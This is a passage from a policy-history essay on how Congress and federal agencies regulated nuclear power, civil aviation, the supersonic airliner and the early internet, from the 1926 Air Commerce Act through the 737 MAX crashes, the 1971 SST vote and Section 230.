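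Trump also told the NRC to reconsider the assumption behind its limits that even small doses of radiation carry some risk. American radiation experts had worked on the view that no dose is certifiably safe since the 1940s. He gave the agency until November 2026 to issue final versions of its revised rules. He also ordered it to cut the staff and work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum that the law requires. The law requires the committee because Anderson put it into the 1957 Act, over the AEC's objections, after the AEC had overridden the committee's advice about a reactor near Detroit.

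## Civil aviation: safety rules from an agency told to promote flying

American aircraft makers and airlines wanted Washington to regulate them. Before 1926 the federal government licensed neither pilots nor civil airplanes, and the industry thought this was driving customers away. The Federal Aviation Administration's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* describes companies that feared chaos in the skies and pressed for safety standards. Boeing's *Cleared for takeoff* (2025) also says aviation needed standards to reach its potential. The regulator and the manufacturer both have reason to remember it that way, but *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, by the archivist Charles Downs, describes an industry with good reasons to want help. The public distrusted flying, airlines could not get liability insurance, and the country had almost no airports or marked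 routes.

The Kelly Act of 1925 moved airmail to private contractors and drew large investors into aviation, which made regulation urgent. Downs thinks the act made some federal regulation inevitable, an unusual use of the word because it describes the law rather than the technology. The airlines of the 1920s asked for inspectors, whereas the nuclear industry later asked Congress to limit its liability.

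### The Morrow Board and the 1926 Act

In September 1925 President Coolidge appointed a board under Dwight Morrow, a banker and old college friend, to calm a political row. General Billy Mitchell, who wanted an independent air force, had accused the administration of criminal neglect after a Navy airship crashed, and his allies in Congress wanted one department for all flying, military and civil. The board's formal task, according to a catalogue entry at UNT Libraries, was to study how best to develop and use aircraft in national defence. The Aerospace Industries Association's *An Estimate of American Air Power* traces the request for a board to what aircraft makers had told the War and Navy departments.

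The board heard 99 witnesses, half of them fliers, and organised its report around six questions. Five concerned military aviation or its relation to civil flying, and one concerned how to promote the civil use of aircraft. The board recommended keeping civil and military aviation apart and creating a bureau for civil flying in the Commerce Department.

Congress largely followed this advice in the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Section 2 made it the Secretary of Commerce's duty "to foster air commerce", and listed investigating accidents and publishing their causes among the ways to do so. That made sense at the time, because fear of crashing kept passengers away. Section 3 told him to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine pilots and write traffic rules. He could also accept airworthiness reports from qualified people employed by the manufacturer, a provision that became important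 ninety years later.

Members argued about the cost of airports, the Secretary's powers and whether the federal government could regulate flights within a single state, but not about whether the country should have airlines. No claim of inevitability was needed to keep that question out of the debate, because airplanes had been flying for more than twenty years and the industry was so weak that the worry was whether it would survive.

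### People under the flight path

Some members of the House objected that the bill took away landowners' rights to the air above their property. Congress answered them for high-flying planes by declaring a public right to navigate above whatever minimum safe altitude the Secretary set. But planes have to go below that altitude to land, and the Act didn't set a rule for people living near the end of a runway, provide for a study of their position or give them anyone to apply to for compensation. Because members had raised owners' rights, this part of the question counts as dropped. Noise probably doesn't count as dropped, because Downs mentions nobody who raised it and, according to the book chapter *Landmarks in the Development of U.S. Aviation Noise Regulation*, people could plausibly treat it as a problem for a few neighbourhoods as late as the mid-1950s.

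The dropped question came up again in a dispute over a chicken farm. Thomas Causby and his wife owned 2.8 acres beside an airport at Greensboro, North Carolina, which the military began using in 1942. Bombers on the approved landing path passed 83 feet above the property and 67 feet above the house. About 150 chickens died after flying into the walls in fright, and the couple gave up the business. The government argued that it owed them nothing because Congress had made the air public.

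In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court ruled for the couple by five votes to two, as *Smithsonian Magazine* recounts. Justice Douglas agreed that the air is a public highway and wrote that the old doctrine of a landowner owning everything up to the heavens "has no place in the modern world". But the minimum altitude for airlines was 500 feet by day, so planes at 83 feet were outside the airspace Congress had made public. The Court held that flights so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of land are a taking of property, for which the Constitution requires the government to pay. The Court declined to say exactly how high a landowner's rights extend.

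Congress responded in the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 by adding the airspace needed for take-off and landing to the public domain. Four years later, in *Griggs v. Allegheny County*, the Supreme Court still held that the owner of Pittsburgh's airport had to compensate a man who lived near it. *Landmarks* argues persuasively that this made airports liable for noise although they did not design engines or control aircraft in flight, while airlines and the FAA, which did, had no direct financial reason to make planes quieter.

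Jets made aircraft noise a national complaint. In 1965 Congress ordered a study of what the noise cost homeowners, but half a century later the government had not published one. In 1966 the FAA warned manufacturers that noise could become the greatest deterrent to the industry's growth. The House unanimously passed a noise bill in June 1968, and it became Public Law 90-411 that July. The law required the FAA to issue noise rules, but also to consider whether each one was "economically reasonable" and "technologically practicable".

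The record of the Senate hearing, *Aircraft Noise Abatement Regulation* (1968), includes a letter in which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare asked that health be a primary concern. The law lists five things the FAA must consider, and health is not among them. Congress delegated aircraft noise as a whole to the FAA and let it judge when to consult other agencies. Congress returned to health in 1972, when it let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) propose noise rules to the FAA, but the EPA's noise office lost its funding about a decade later.

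The FAA was slow to regulate aircraft noise at first, then had some success. Its 1969 rule covered only new designs. According to NoiseQuest's *Noise Basics*, the FAA extended the rule to newly built planes of older designs in 1973, and in 1976 it ordered the loudest large jets retired by 1985. The Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights* reports that the fleet is 75 percent quieter than in the 1970s. About 400,000 people still live where average noise exceeds the FAA's guideline for homes. Their local governments can do little because federal laws since the 1970s have preempted, or displaced, local control, as Kristin Falzone explains in *Airport Noise Pollution*.

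### The end of the dual mandate, on paper

The 1958 Act created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, and it required the agency to both regulate and promote civil aviation. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, the FAA kept both duties until 1996.

On 11 May that year, a fire broke out in the cargo hold of ValuJet Flight 592, which crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A shipment of old oxygen generators that should not have been in the hold caused the fire. But after a cargo fire in 1988, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, had urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds. The FAA had refused, judging that the benefits did not justify the cost.

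Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon described the same kind of choice in the *Congressional Record* for 2 October 1996. He found it unacceptable that an official who thought a costly device would greatly improve safety had to weigh that benefit against the expense to the industry. He was partly wrong about the remedy, because any safety regulator has to consider costs, whether or not it also has a duty to promote flying. That duty matters because it puts the regulator on the industry's side when the numbers are uncertain.

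Senator Olympia Snowe of Maine said the next day that the new law would "lay this issue to rest, once and for all" by making safety the FAA's only mission. The section was headed "Elimination of dual mandate", but the negotiators who wrote it said in their conference report that it would not require changes to the FAA's organisation or functions, and that its purpose was to "address any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict. They made safety and security the highest priority and deleted some promotional language, but kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The Senate approved the whole bill by 92 votes to 2, after several days of argument, mostly about a labour provision for Federal Express.

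### Drones by September 2015

The FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which President Obama signed in February 2012, gave the FAA until 30 September 2015 to integrate civil drones safely into the national airspace. Congress set this deadline without knowing whether drones could reliably detect and avoid other aircraft. In 2013 the industry's trade association, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, argued against delay, estimating that each year's postponement would cost the country more than $10 billion.

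The drone provisions contained nothing on privacy. The American Civil Liberties Union had published a report on aerial surveillance two months earlier, but the main congressional hearings on the subject came after the law, so Congress seems to have overlooked privacy rather than dropped it. That explanation no longer held after September 2012, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, reported that no federal agency had specific legal responsibility for drone privacy across the government. More than a hundred organisations and experts had already petitioned the FAA for a privacy rule. The FAA required its drone test sites to publish privacy policies, but it refused the petition in 2014, saying that privacy was not an immediate safety concern.

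The FAA missed the deadline. Its first general rule for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016 and mostly confined them to daylight, below 400 feet and within the operator's sight. That April the Senate had passed an aviation bill with provisions on drone privacy. The shorter law that Congress enacted in July left them out.

Congress returned to drone privacy in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, but only weakly. The act declared that drone flights should respect privacy, ordered another GAO review, and let the Federal Trade Commission act against commercial operators who break their own privacy policies, which leaves out operators who have no policy. Some states have gone further. Since 2013, for example, Florida has generally required police to get a warrant before gathering evidence by drone. But when Newton, Massachusetts, banned low drone flights over private land without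 the owner's permission, a federal judge struck down the ban in 2017 because it conflicted with the FAA's authority. Small drones fly in the low airspace whose ownership the Supreme Court had declined to settle in Causby's case.

Congress has since concentrated on expanding drone use and on security. A 2024 law required the FAA to write a rule letting drones routinely fly beyond the operator's sight, and the FAA proposed one in August 2025, after President Trump ordered it to hurry. In December 2025 Congress gave trained state and local police the power to bring down threatening drones, in time for the 2026 football World Cup.

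### Manufacturers certifying their own aircraft

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every airplane. It relies on manufacturers' employees, as the Commerce Department did before it, and since 2009 it has let Boeing manage a large unit of Boeing staff who certify work on the FAA's behalf. By the late 2010s this unit had about 1,500 people, overseen by an FAA office of about 45.

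The FAA Reauthorization Act, the same law that revived drone privacy, pushed this further when Trump signed it on 5 October 2018. Once the FAA had approved a company's procedures manual, it had to delegate fully every function in the manual, unless it later found that safety required a limit. Previously, unease had been enough reason for the FAA to hold work back. The law also required the FAA to set targets for eliminating certification delays and making full use of delegation.

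Twenty-four days later a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The FAA had certified the MAX in March 2017, so the new law did not cause the crash. Boeing had developed the plane in a hurry to compete with a more efficient Airbus, and had added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on only one sensor at a time. During testing Boeing made the software much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about it.

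After the crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about fifteen more crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, and killed 157 people.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and it may not delegate findings on critical systems until its own staff have checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Managers who pressure those employees face penalties. Congress sensibly kept delegation, since the people who understand a new aircraft best usually work for the company that designed it. The act also gave manufacturers two years before newly certified aircraft would need a modern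 system for alerting crews to faults. When two MAX models were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in exchange for other safety improvements.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX over Oregon because Boeing's workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA then capped production of the MAX. By September 2025 the FAA was again letting Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for some planes, a job the agency had taken back entirely for the MAX in 2019.

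### How much harm did it do?

A defender of this history can point to the results. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety* (2024), calculated that passengers worldwide faced about one death per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Countries that let airlines grow found the faults and fixed them, and few activities have become so much safer while growing so fast. A debate in 1926 over whether to have airlines would probably have added only delay, and a country that decided against them would have lost a great deal.

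They could do that because a crash is hard to miss. It happens at a known time and place, kills a limited number of people, and leaves wreckage. Regulators can then ground that model, as they did with the MAX within days of the second crash. In Collingridge's terms, the decision to fly a particular airplane is corrigible.

Independent accident investigation did much to make flying safer, but Congress took decades to secure that independence. After a 1935 crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting, the Commerce Department investigated and blamed the airline, its crew and the weather forecast. A Senate committee blamed the department's own navigation aids. In 1938 Congress set up a separate safety board, but two years later its job passed to the agency that regulated airline fares and routes. The NTSB took over in 1967 and became fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975.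 Courts may not use its reports as evidence in damages suits, so investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays.

This is a good defence of regulation without early scrutiny, but it gives less support to permissionless innovation, because the federal government began certifying planes and pilots at the industry's request, before the airlines had many passengers. Investigation also works best after people have died. The NTSB had identified the danger in ValuJet's cargo hold eight years before the crash. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators soon found that the FAA already had data showing more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there. When Congress added flights at the airport in 2024, the four senators from Maryland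 and Virginia cast the only Senate votes against the law, warning that the airport was already too crowded.

Regulators have dealt less well with aviation's slower harms than with crashes, and they do not ground airplanes for them. Noise wears people down without causing a wreck. Jet engines emit about 2.5 percent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, but no particular injury can be traced to the emissions of any one flight.

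The harms of other technologies resemble aircraft noise more than a plane crash. A large reactor accident can be quick to notice, but it is rare, the damage it could do has no agreed upper limit, and it may cause cancers decades later that doctors cannot tell from any others. Harm from social media shows up, if at all, as a difference between large groups of young people whose lives differ in many other ways. Self-driving cars come closest to airplanes because their crashes are visible, though the company usually holds the data that explain them. A person harmed by an AI system's mistaken decision may not know that software was involved, and anyone with a copy of a released model can keep running it after the developer withdraws it.

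## The supersonic airliner: Congress asks whether and stops paying in 1971

In November 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound. Three days after the announcement Najeeb Halaby, who ran the FAA, wrote to President Kennedy in favour of an American supersonic transport, or SST. He warned that if the United States did not start at once, its airlines would buy foreign aircraft and the country would lose $3 billion in capital, $4 billion in income and 50,000 jobs. The Soviet Union was working on a similar aircraft, the Tupolev Tu-144.

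This was a race argument, but Halaby also claimed unconditionally that supersonic airliners would arrive. "The supersonics are coming—as surely as tomorrow," he told critics, adding that by 1980 they would be flying in one and trying to remember what the debate had been about. One promotional film called subsonic jumbo jets a passing fad. Halaby had some evidence for his prediction. In the spring of 1963 Pan American took options on six Concordes, and its head, Juan Trippe, made it known that the airline would buy from Europe if it had to. Kennedy was angry with Pan American, but he announced an American programme that June. By October 1969, 26 airlines had reserved 122 places in the queue for Boeing's version.

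### Why Congress kept getting a vote

Kennedy proposed that the government pay up to three-quarters of the development cost, to a maximum of $750 million, and recover the money from royalties on sales. The manufacturers thought the remaining quarter was too much to risk. By the time Boeing beat Lockheed for the contract at the end of 1966, the government was ready to pay about 90 percent of the prototypes' cost. The airlines also had doubts, and their international association published a nearly impossible list of requirements for any SST as a warning to its promoters. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, distrusted Halaby's forecasts and pressed for more studies.

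The people with money at stake were reluctant, as reactor insurers had been in the 1950s, and their reluctance was evidence about the project. Congress overcame the insurers' reluctance with a single law, which it then left alone for eight years. It could not do the same with the SST, because the aircraft needed a new appropriation every year, and each one gave opponents a chance to cut the funding. If Boeing had paid for the aircraft itself, opponents would have had to pass a law to stop it, which is much harder than defeating a budget item. The FAA would have decided only whether the finished airplane met its rules.

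Technical problems gave them more of these chances. Boeing had won with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but the pivots weighed so much that the aircraft could not fly far enough. The company dropped the swing wing in October 1968 and started on a smaller, fixed-wing version, two years behind schedule.

### Six months of booms over Oklahoma City

An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a cone of compressed air behind it, and people on the ground hear a boom when the cone passes over them. Because this happens throughout the supersonic part of the flight, a supersonic airliner crossing the country would disturb people who lived nowhere near an airport.

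To find out whether residents would put up with sonic booms, the FAA had Air Force jets make 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City between 3 February and 30 July 1964, eight a day starting at seven in the morning. It chose a city that was likely to be friendly, where many residents worked at an FAA centre or an Air Force base and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate. The booms measured 1.0 to 1.5 pounds per square foot for the first twelve weeks and 1.5 to 2.0 for the rest, about what engineers expected from an SST. The agency wanted to measure damage to buildings and changes in public attitudes, and to collect data for insurance.

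In the first fourteen weeks the booms broke 147 windows in the city's two tallest buildings. A judge refused to stop the tests, calling them a vital national need. Residents made 9,594 complaints of damage and filed 4,629 formal claims, 94 percent of which the FAA rejected. The government later lost a class action over its handling of the claims.

Meanwhile, the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago interviewed nearly 3,000 adults three times. In the first round, about nine in ten said they could live indefinitely with eight booms a day. In the last, 73 percent did. The FAA correctly stressed that an overwhelming majority could learn to live with the booms. But after half a year of booms, a quarter of the people in a sympathetic city said they could not, and that share was growing as the booms got stronger. The tests also included no booms at night.

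The political damage was worse than the survey results suggested. Senator Mike Monroney of Oklahoma, one of the aircraft's main supporters, received hundreds of letters about the FAA's "cavalier manner" with claims and turned against the project. President Johnson's advisers moved sonic-boom policy from the FAA to the National Academy of Sciences. Interior Secretary Stewart Udall complained that the Academy's committee included no conservationists.

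### The case against the aircraft

William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. His paperback handbook described each flight as laying a "bang-zone" fifty miles wide and two thousand miles long. The Oklahoma booms had covered a strip no more than sixteen miles wide, but the fighters and bombers that made them flew lower than an SST would. The Nixon administration answered that the SST would fly supersonically only over water. Opponents doubted that the promise would last, because an airliner confined to ocean routes would have fewer customers, which would give its makers good reason to ask for land routes later.

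Airport noise was a separate problem, which a promise to stay over the ocean did not solve. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led a review of the programme for the White House, testified in 1970 that an SST would make as much noise on take-off as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. The White House withheld his panel's report, which recommended cancellation, from the public until after the votes. By early 1971 Boeing's engineers believed that they could meet the noise limit for new subsonic jets, though doing so would add weight, and a government advisory panel accepted their conclusion.

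An SST would burn far more fuel per passenger than a subsonic jet and would have to recover the cost by making more trips. Economists as politically different as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson opposed the subsidy, arguing that private investors would finance the aircraft if it could pay for itself. Supporters cited the race to build a supersonic airliner and the jobs the program would provide. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, said a vote for the SST would secure 13,000 jobs at once and many more later.

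Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat known for attacking wasteful spending, brought these critics together. He chaired a subcommittee of the Joint Economic Committee, which had no responsibility for aviation and no reason to protect it. In May 1970 he called Russell Train, Nixon's own chief environmental adviser, who testified that 500 SSTs flying for years at 65,000 feet could increase the water in the stratosphere by 50 to 100 percent. That might warm the ground and interfere with the formation of ozone, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The Sierra Club and other conservation groups formed a coalition against the aircraft the same year. Taxpayers' advocates, economists and people who lived near airports could all oppose it without agreeing on much else.

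### The votes

In May 1970 the House voted 102 to 86 against an amendment to cut the SST's funding. The count recorded no names, and most members did not vote. On 3 December the Senate voted 52 to 41 to cut the funding. Negotiators from the two chambers restored most of it, and Proxmire then held up the bill until the leaders agreed to fund the SST only to the end of March, which meant Congress would have to decide again by then.

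The House had meanwhile changed its rules to record how each member voted on amendments. On 18 March 1971 it voted 217 to 203 for an amendment by Sidney Yates, an Illinois Democrat, to end the funding, then confirmed the decision by 215 to 204. On 24 March the Senate also voted to end the funding, by 51 to 46. In May the House narrowly voted to restore the money, but Boeing said that starting again would cost at least $500 million more, and the Senate refused.

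The margins were so small that Proxmire's filibuster, the recorded vote, the delays and the cost may each have moved enough members to decide the outcome. Nobody can say that members voted no because they had stopped believing that SSTs were coming. Some probably still believed it but thought Boeing should pay for its own. The claim of inevitability failed in a narrower sense, in that it did not stop Congress from asking whether to build an SST, because the program's funding came up in the budget every year.

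### What members knew about ozone

Ozone was a minor argument in the debate, and the version members heard was mostly wrong. Before the votes, scientists worried chiefly about water vapour's effect on ozone. James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, told a House subcommittee early in March 1971 that ozone loss could cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year. Silvio Conte, a Massachusetts Republican who supported the SST, responded by bringing up McDonald's interest in flying saucers. In 1970, a large summer study sponsored by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had judged the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust unimportant.

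In the week of the House vote, the Berkeley chemist Harold Johnston attended a government workshop in Colorado where others treated the nitrogen oxides in SST exhaust as unimportant. He thought they were badly mistaken. In August he published calculations in *Science* that exhaust from 500 SSTs could cut the ozone layer by about half. Congress paid for a three-year federal study, which confirmed that nitrogen oxides could damage the ozone layer. Later measurements reduced the estimated effect, and by 1995 a group including David Fahey, of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, put the loss from a fleet of 500 at 1 to 2 percent. Fahey did not think a loss of that size ruled out a better-designed SST.

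Members had a plausible worry about the wrong chemical, and nobody could estimate the harm with much confidence until later, so Congress does not deserve the credit it sometimes gets for saving the ozone layer. Collingridge described this situation, but Congress did not need to resolve it, because it could decline to fund the aircraft on grounds of cost and noise, which it understood much better.

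### The predictions and what happened

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The FAA expected a market for 500 SSTs by 1990. | Britain and France put 14 Concordes into airline service, all with their own national airlines. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. |
| Halaby expected American airlines to turn to foreign suppliers. | No American airline bought a Concorde. American aerospace exports rose from about $3.4 billion in 1970 to $15.5 billion in 1980, roughly doubling after inflation. |
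| The promotional film expected jumbo jets to be a brief fad. | Boeing built the 747 for more than fifty years. |
| George Meany, the head of the main union federation, conceded in 1971 that the first race was lost but wanted the country to compete for the SSTs of the 1980s and 1990s. | Nobody put a second generation into service. |

Boeing cut more than 60,000 jobs around this time, and in 1971 a billboard near Seattle's airport read "Will the last person leaving Seattle turn out the lights." Most of the cuts came before the vote, as airlines ordered fewer subsonic jets and government contracts ended.

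In the race argument, Halaby was right that Europe and the Soviet Union would build supersonic airliners, but wrong that airlines would want many of them. A country that stayed out of the race would lose only if the market was worth having, which the doubters had questioned. Airlines held options on 74 Concordes when Congress voted, which made demand look much firmer than it was.

The doubters were also lucky. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, which nobody in the 1971 debate had forecast, and this hurt Concorde because it burned so much fuel. American policy also helped make the prediction false. In 1973 the FAA used powers from the 1968 noise law to ban civil supersonic flight over land, which closed the routes between New York and California to Concorde. Pan American and TWA had already dropped their options that January, but the FAA had proposed the ban three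 years earlier. A country with a large share of the world's air travellers can weaken an airliner's prospects this way, but not a weapon's, because a rival can use a weapon without needing customers.

One case also cannot show how often race arguments are right. The argument for an American SST was partly right about European competition but wrong about which aircraft would matter. European firms that had worked together on Concorde went on to form Airbus, which sold ordinary subsonic jets and by 2003 was delivering more airliners than Boeing. An American SST would not have helped against that competition.

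Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, partly because members had struggled to judge conflicting claims about the SST.

### The ban comes up again

The FAA's 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land was meant to prevent sonic booms. Its researchers could not name a level of boom that the public would accept, so the agency allowed none, though it noted that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", that gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the ban. The agency missed that deadline and published its proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a year after the order. Comments closed on 17 August 2026. *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* (de Vries, 2026) reports that at the end of that month the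 FAA had issued no final rule and the ban remained in force.

The proposal would let an airliner fly supersonically over land if its boom measured no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground. That is between a fourteenth and an eighteenth of the pressure of the stronger Oklahoma City booms. Pilots would meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Air is usually warmer near the ground, and sound travels faster through warm air, so at the right height and speed the shock wave bends back upward before reaching the ground. This leaves a low rumble that NASA compared to street noise. The method works only up to about Mach 1.3, even in good conditions.

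Congress is moving in the same direction. The House passed the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act by voice vote on 24 March 2026, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved its version on 22 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. In the House debate reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), every member who spoke supported the bill. David Taylor, an Ohio Republican, imagined flying from Washington to Los Angeles in two hours. That would require an average speed of about Mach 1.7, which is too fast for Mach cutoff, so the flight would violate the bill's condition.

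The race argument has returned too. The bill's sponsor, Troy Nehls of Texas, told Fox Business that the bill would keep the country from falling behind "our foreign adversaries", and Senator Mike Lee tied it to national security in a statement from Senator Budd's office. Blake Scholl, whose company Boom Supersonic is developing an airliner for Mach cutoff, called a supersonic revival "inevitable" after the FAA published its draft, de Vries reports. Boom has raised its money mainly from private investors, so Congress has no annual appropriation to refuse this time.

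Noise is still an issue because of the old ban on supersonic flight over land. Supporters of supersonic flight have to explain why lifting the ban would not bring back the booms. The House bill requires that no boom reach the ground and that the FAA hold new SSTs to the take-off and landing limits for subsonic aircraft. The FAA has left airport noise to a later rule.

The argument is now about how to measure the boom. Pressure alone does not capture how sharp or low-pitched a sound is, and experts advising the UN's aviation body set pressure aside in 2014 after considering about seventy measures. The FAA admitted that it lacked the data to say what people would tolerate, and set its proposed limit at the level at which test flights left no recognisable boom. That limit is cautious for now, but it is a poor basis for loosening the rule later. Before proposing it, the agency held eight listening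 sessions, all with manufacturers and trade associations. It declined to wait for an international standard, due in 2031, because waiting would hold back the industry.

Pollution gets less attention than it did in 1970. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, and the Sierra Club asked the FAA in August to keep the ban, saying supersonic aircraft burn seven to nine times as much fuel as ordinary ones. They also warned of booms reaching tens of miles to either side of a flight path, though the proposed limit would still forbid those. The House bill has no provision on emissions. In the debate, Shomari Figures, an Alabama Democrat, said he was encouraged that manufacturers were designing their aircraft to run on sustainable fuel. The FAA expects its rule to have no environmental effects and has exempted it from environmental review, and a further exclusion in August may also exempt high-altitude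 supersonic test flights from a full review, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

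## The internet and social media: from the 1996 liability law to age limits

Congress never held yearly votes on the internet, as it had on the supersonic airliner. The federal government had paid for the early networks, and in December 1992 Vice President-elect Al Gore still wanted the government to build the next ones and pass them to industry later. By July 1997 the White House had decided that private companies should lead, a reversal that Simon (1998), in *Present at the Creation*, found extraordinary. Between those dates Congress made its most important decision about the new medium by passing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which determined who could be sued for what people posted online.

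### Two rulings about bulletin boards

In the early 1990s many Americans went online through subscription services such as CompuServe and Prodigy, which carried discussion boards and newsletters. In 1991 a federal court in New York considered whether CompuServe was liable for false statements in a newsletter it carried. CompuServe didn't review the newsletter before it appeared, so the judge treated the company like a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or should have known what was in it.

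Prodigy sold itself as a family service. It screened posts for offensive words and had volunteers enforce its rules. In 1994 somebody on its finance board accused the investment firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Because the poster was anonymous, the firm sued Prodigy (WFSU, 2018). The accusation was fair, and the firm's founder later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. But in May 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy, by policing its boards, had become a publisher like a newspaper and was responsible for everything on them.

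Together, the rulings meant that a company was fairly safe if it removed no posts but became liable for all the rest once it removed some bad ones. Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill to reverse this a little over a month later. They called it the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act, according to Lawfare.

The provision that became Section 230 has two main parts. Nobody may treat a provider or user of an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A provider is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. Companies remain responsible for what they write. The law preempts conflicting state laws but does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. The First Amendment would defeat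 some of the same lawsuits, but Brannon and Holmes (2021) conclude in *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, that it probably protects companies less than the statute does.

The House adopted the Cox-Wyden measure on 4 August 1995 by 420 votes to 4, as an amendment to a larger telecommunications bill. The Senate had already voted 84 to 16 for a rival proposal from James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, to make it a crime to show minors indecent material online. Cox explains in *Section 230* (2022) that he and Wyden wrote their bill in opposition to Exon's. The final act contained both. According to Above the Law's *Author Of Section 230 Chris Cox Says All The Critics Are Wrong* (2020), 84 senators had gone on record against pornography and could not easily explain a reversal, so the negotiators avoided choosing. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down Exon's indecency provisions as a violation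 of free speech but left the Cox-Wyden measure, Section 230, in place.

### The harms its authors had in view

Cox and Wyden were thinking about pornography reaching children and about companies that would not filter it for fear of lawsuits. The negotiators' report, reproduced in Goldman's *47 USC 230's Legislative History*, gives overruling the Prodigy decision as one of the section's specific purposes. On the House floor, Cox talked about helping parents control what came into the home. Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, pointed out that no company could edit "thousands of pages of information every day".

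Members therefore discussed a risk and chose a remedy for it, but they seem to have said little about what happens to a person injured by a post when the company refuses to help. Kenneth Zeran was in that position. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts mocking the victims and gave Zeran's telephone number. He received death threats and repeatedly asked the company to take the posts down and keep them down. In November 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected America Online even though Zeran had told it about the posts. The statute doesn't mention notice, so judges decided a question that Congress had barely considered.

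Unlike the Price-Anderson Act, Section 230 came with no fund for victims and no expiry date, so Congress has never had to renew it.

### "When not to act"

On 1 July 1997, five days after the Supreme Court's decision, President Clinton released *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. The other four were that governments should avoid undue restrictions, keep any necessary law minimal and predictable, take account of the internet's peculiarities, and deal with online commerce globally. The White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997) records that Clinton also directed federal agencies to encourage industry to regulate itself wherever appropriate.

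The White House framework on electronic commerce warned that governments could "facilitate electronic trade or inhibit it", and that knowing "when not to act" would be crucial. It did not claim that electronic commerce would arrive whatever governments did. Section 230's findings similarly credit the internet's flourishing to a minimum of government regulation, which implies that more regulation could have stunted it.

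Members of Congress argued both that regulation would harm the internet and that nobody could control it anyway. Cox told the House that the country didn't want a "Federal Computer Commission" with an army of bureaucrats. Newt Gingrich, the Speaker, opposed Exon's bill and admired the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler, who described an information age sweeping away industrial society like a wave. The two arguments are in tension, but a clumsy rule can ruin small services and still fail to stop pornography from abroad.

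In March 2000, while asking Congress to approve permanent normal trade relations with China, Clinton gave the best-known version of the claim that nobody could control the internet. He wished the Chinese government luck and compared the attempt to nailing Jell-O to a wall. Congress approved the trade bill that year. The internet spread in China as predicted, reaching hundreds of millions of users and producing large domestic companies, but in a heavily censored form that the government chose.

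### Privacy

The 1996 act included a privacy rule for telephone companies' customer records but none for websites, which looks like an oversight. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had started studying online privacy only in 1995, and web advertising was barely a year old when Congress was drafting the bill.

Four years later the oversight explanation no longer works. In May 2000 the FTC surveyed a random sample of commercial sites with more than 39,000 visitors a month. It checked whether each site told visitors what data it collected, gave them a choice about its use, let them see their own records, and kept the data secure. Only 20 percent did all four, according to the FTC's announcement. Among the hundred most popular sites, 42 percent did. Three of the five commissioners concluded that self-regulation was not enough and asked Congress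 for a law. In July the FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) added recommendations on advertising networks, which follow people from site to site.

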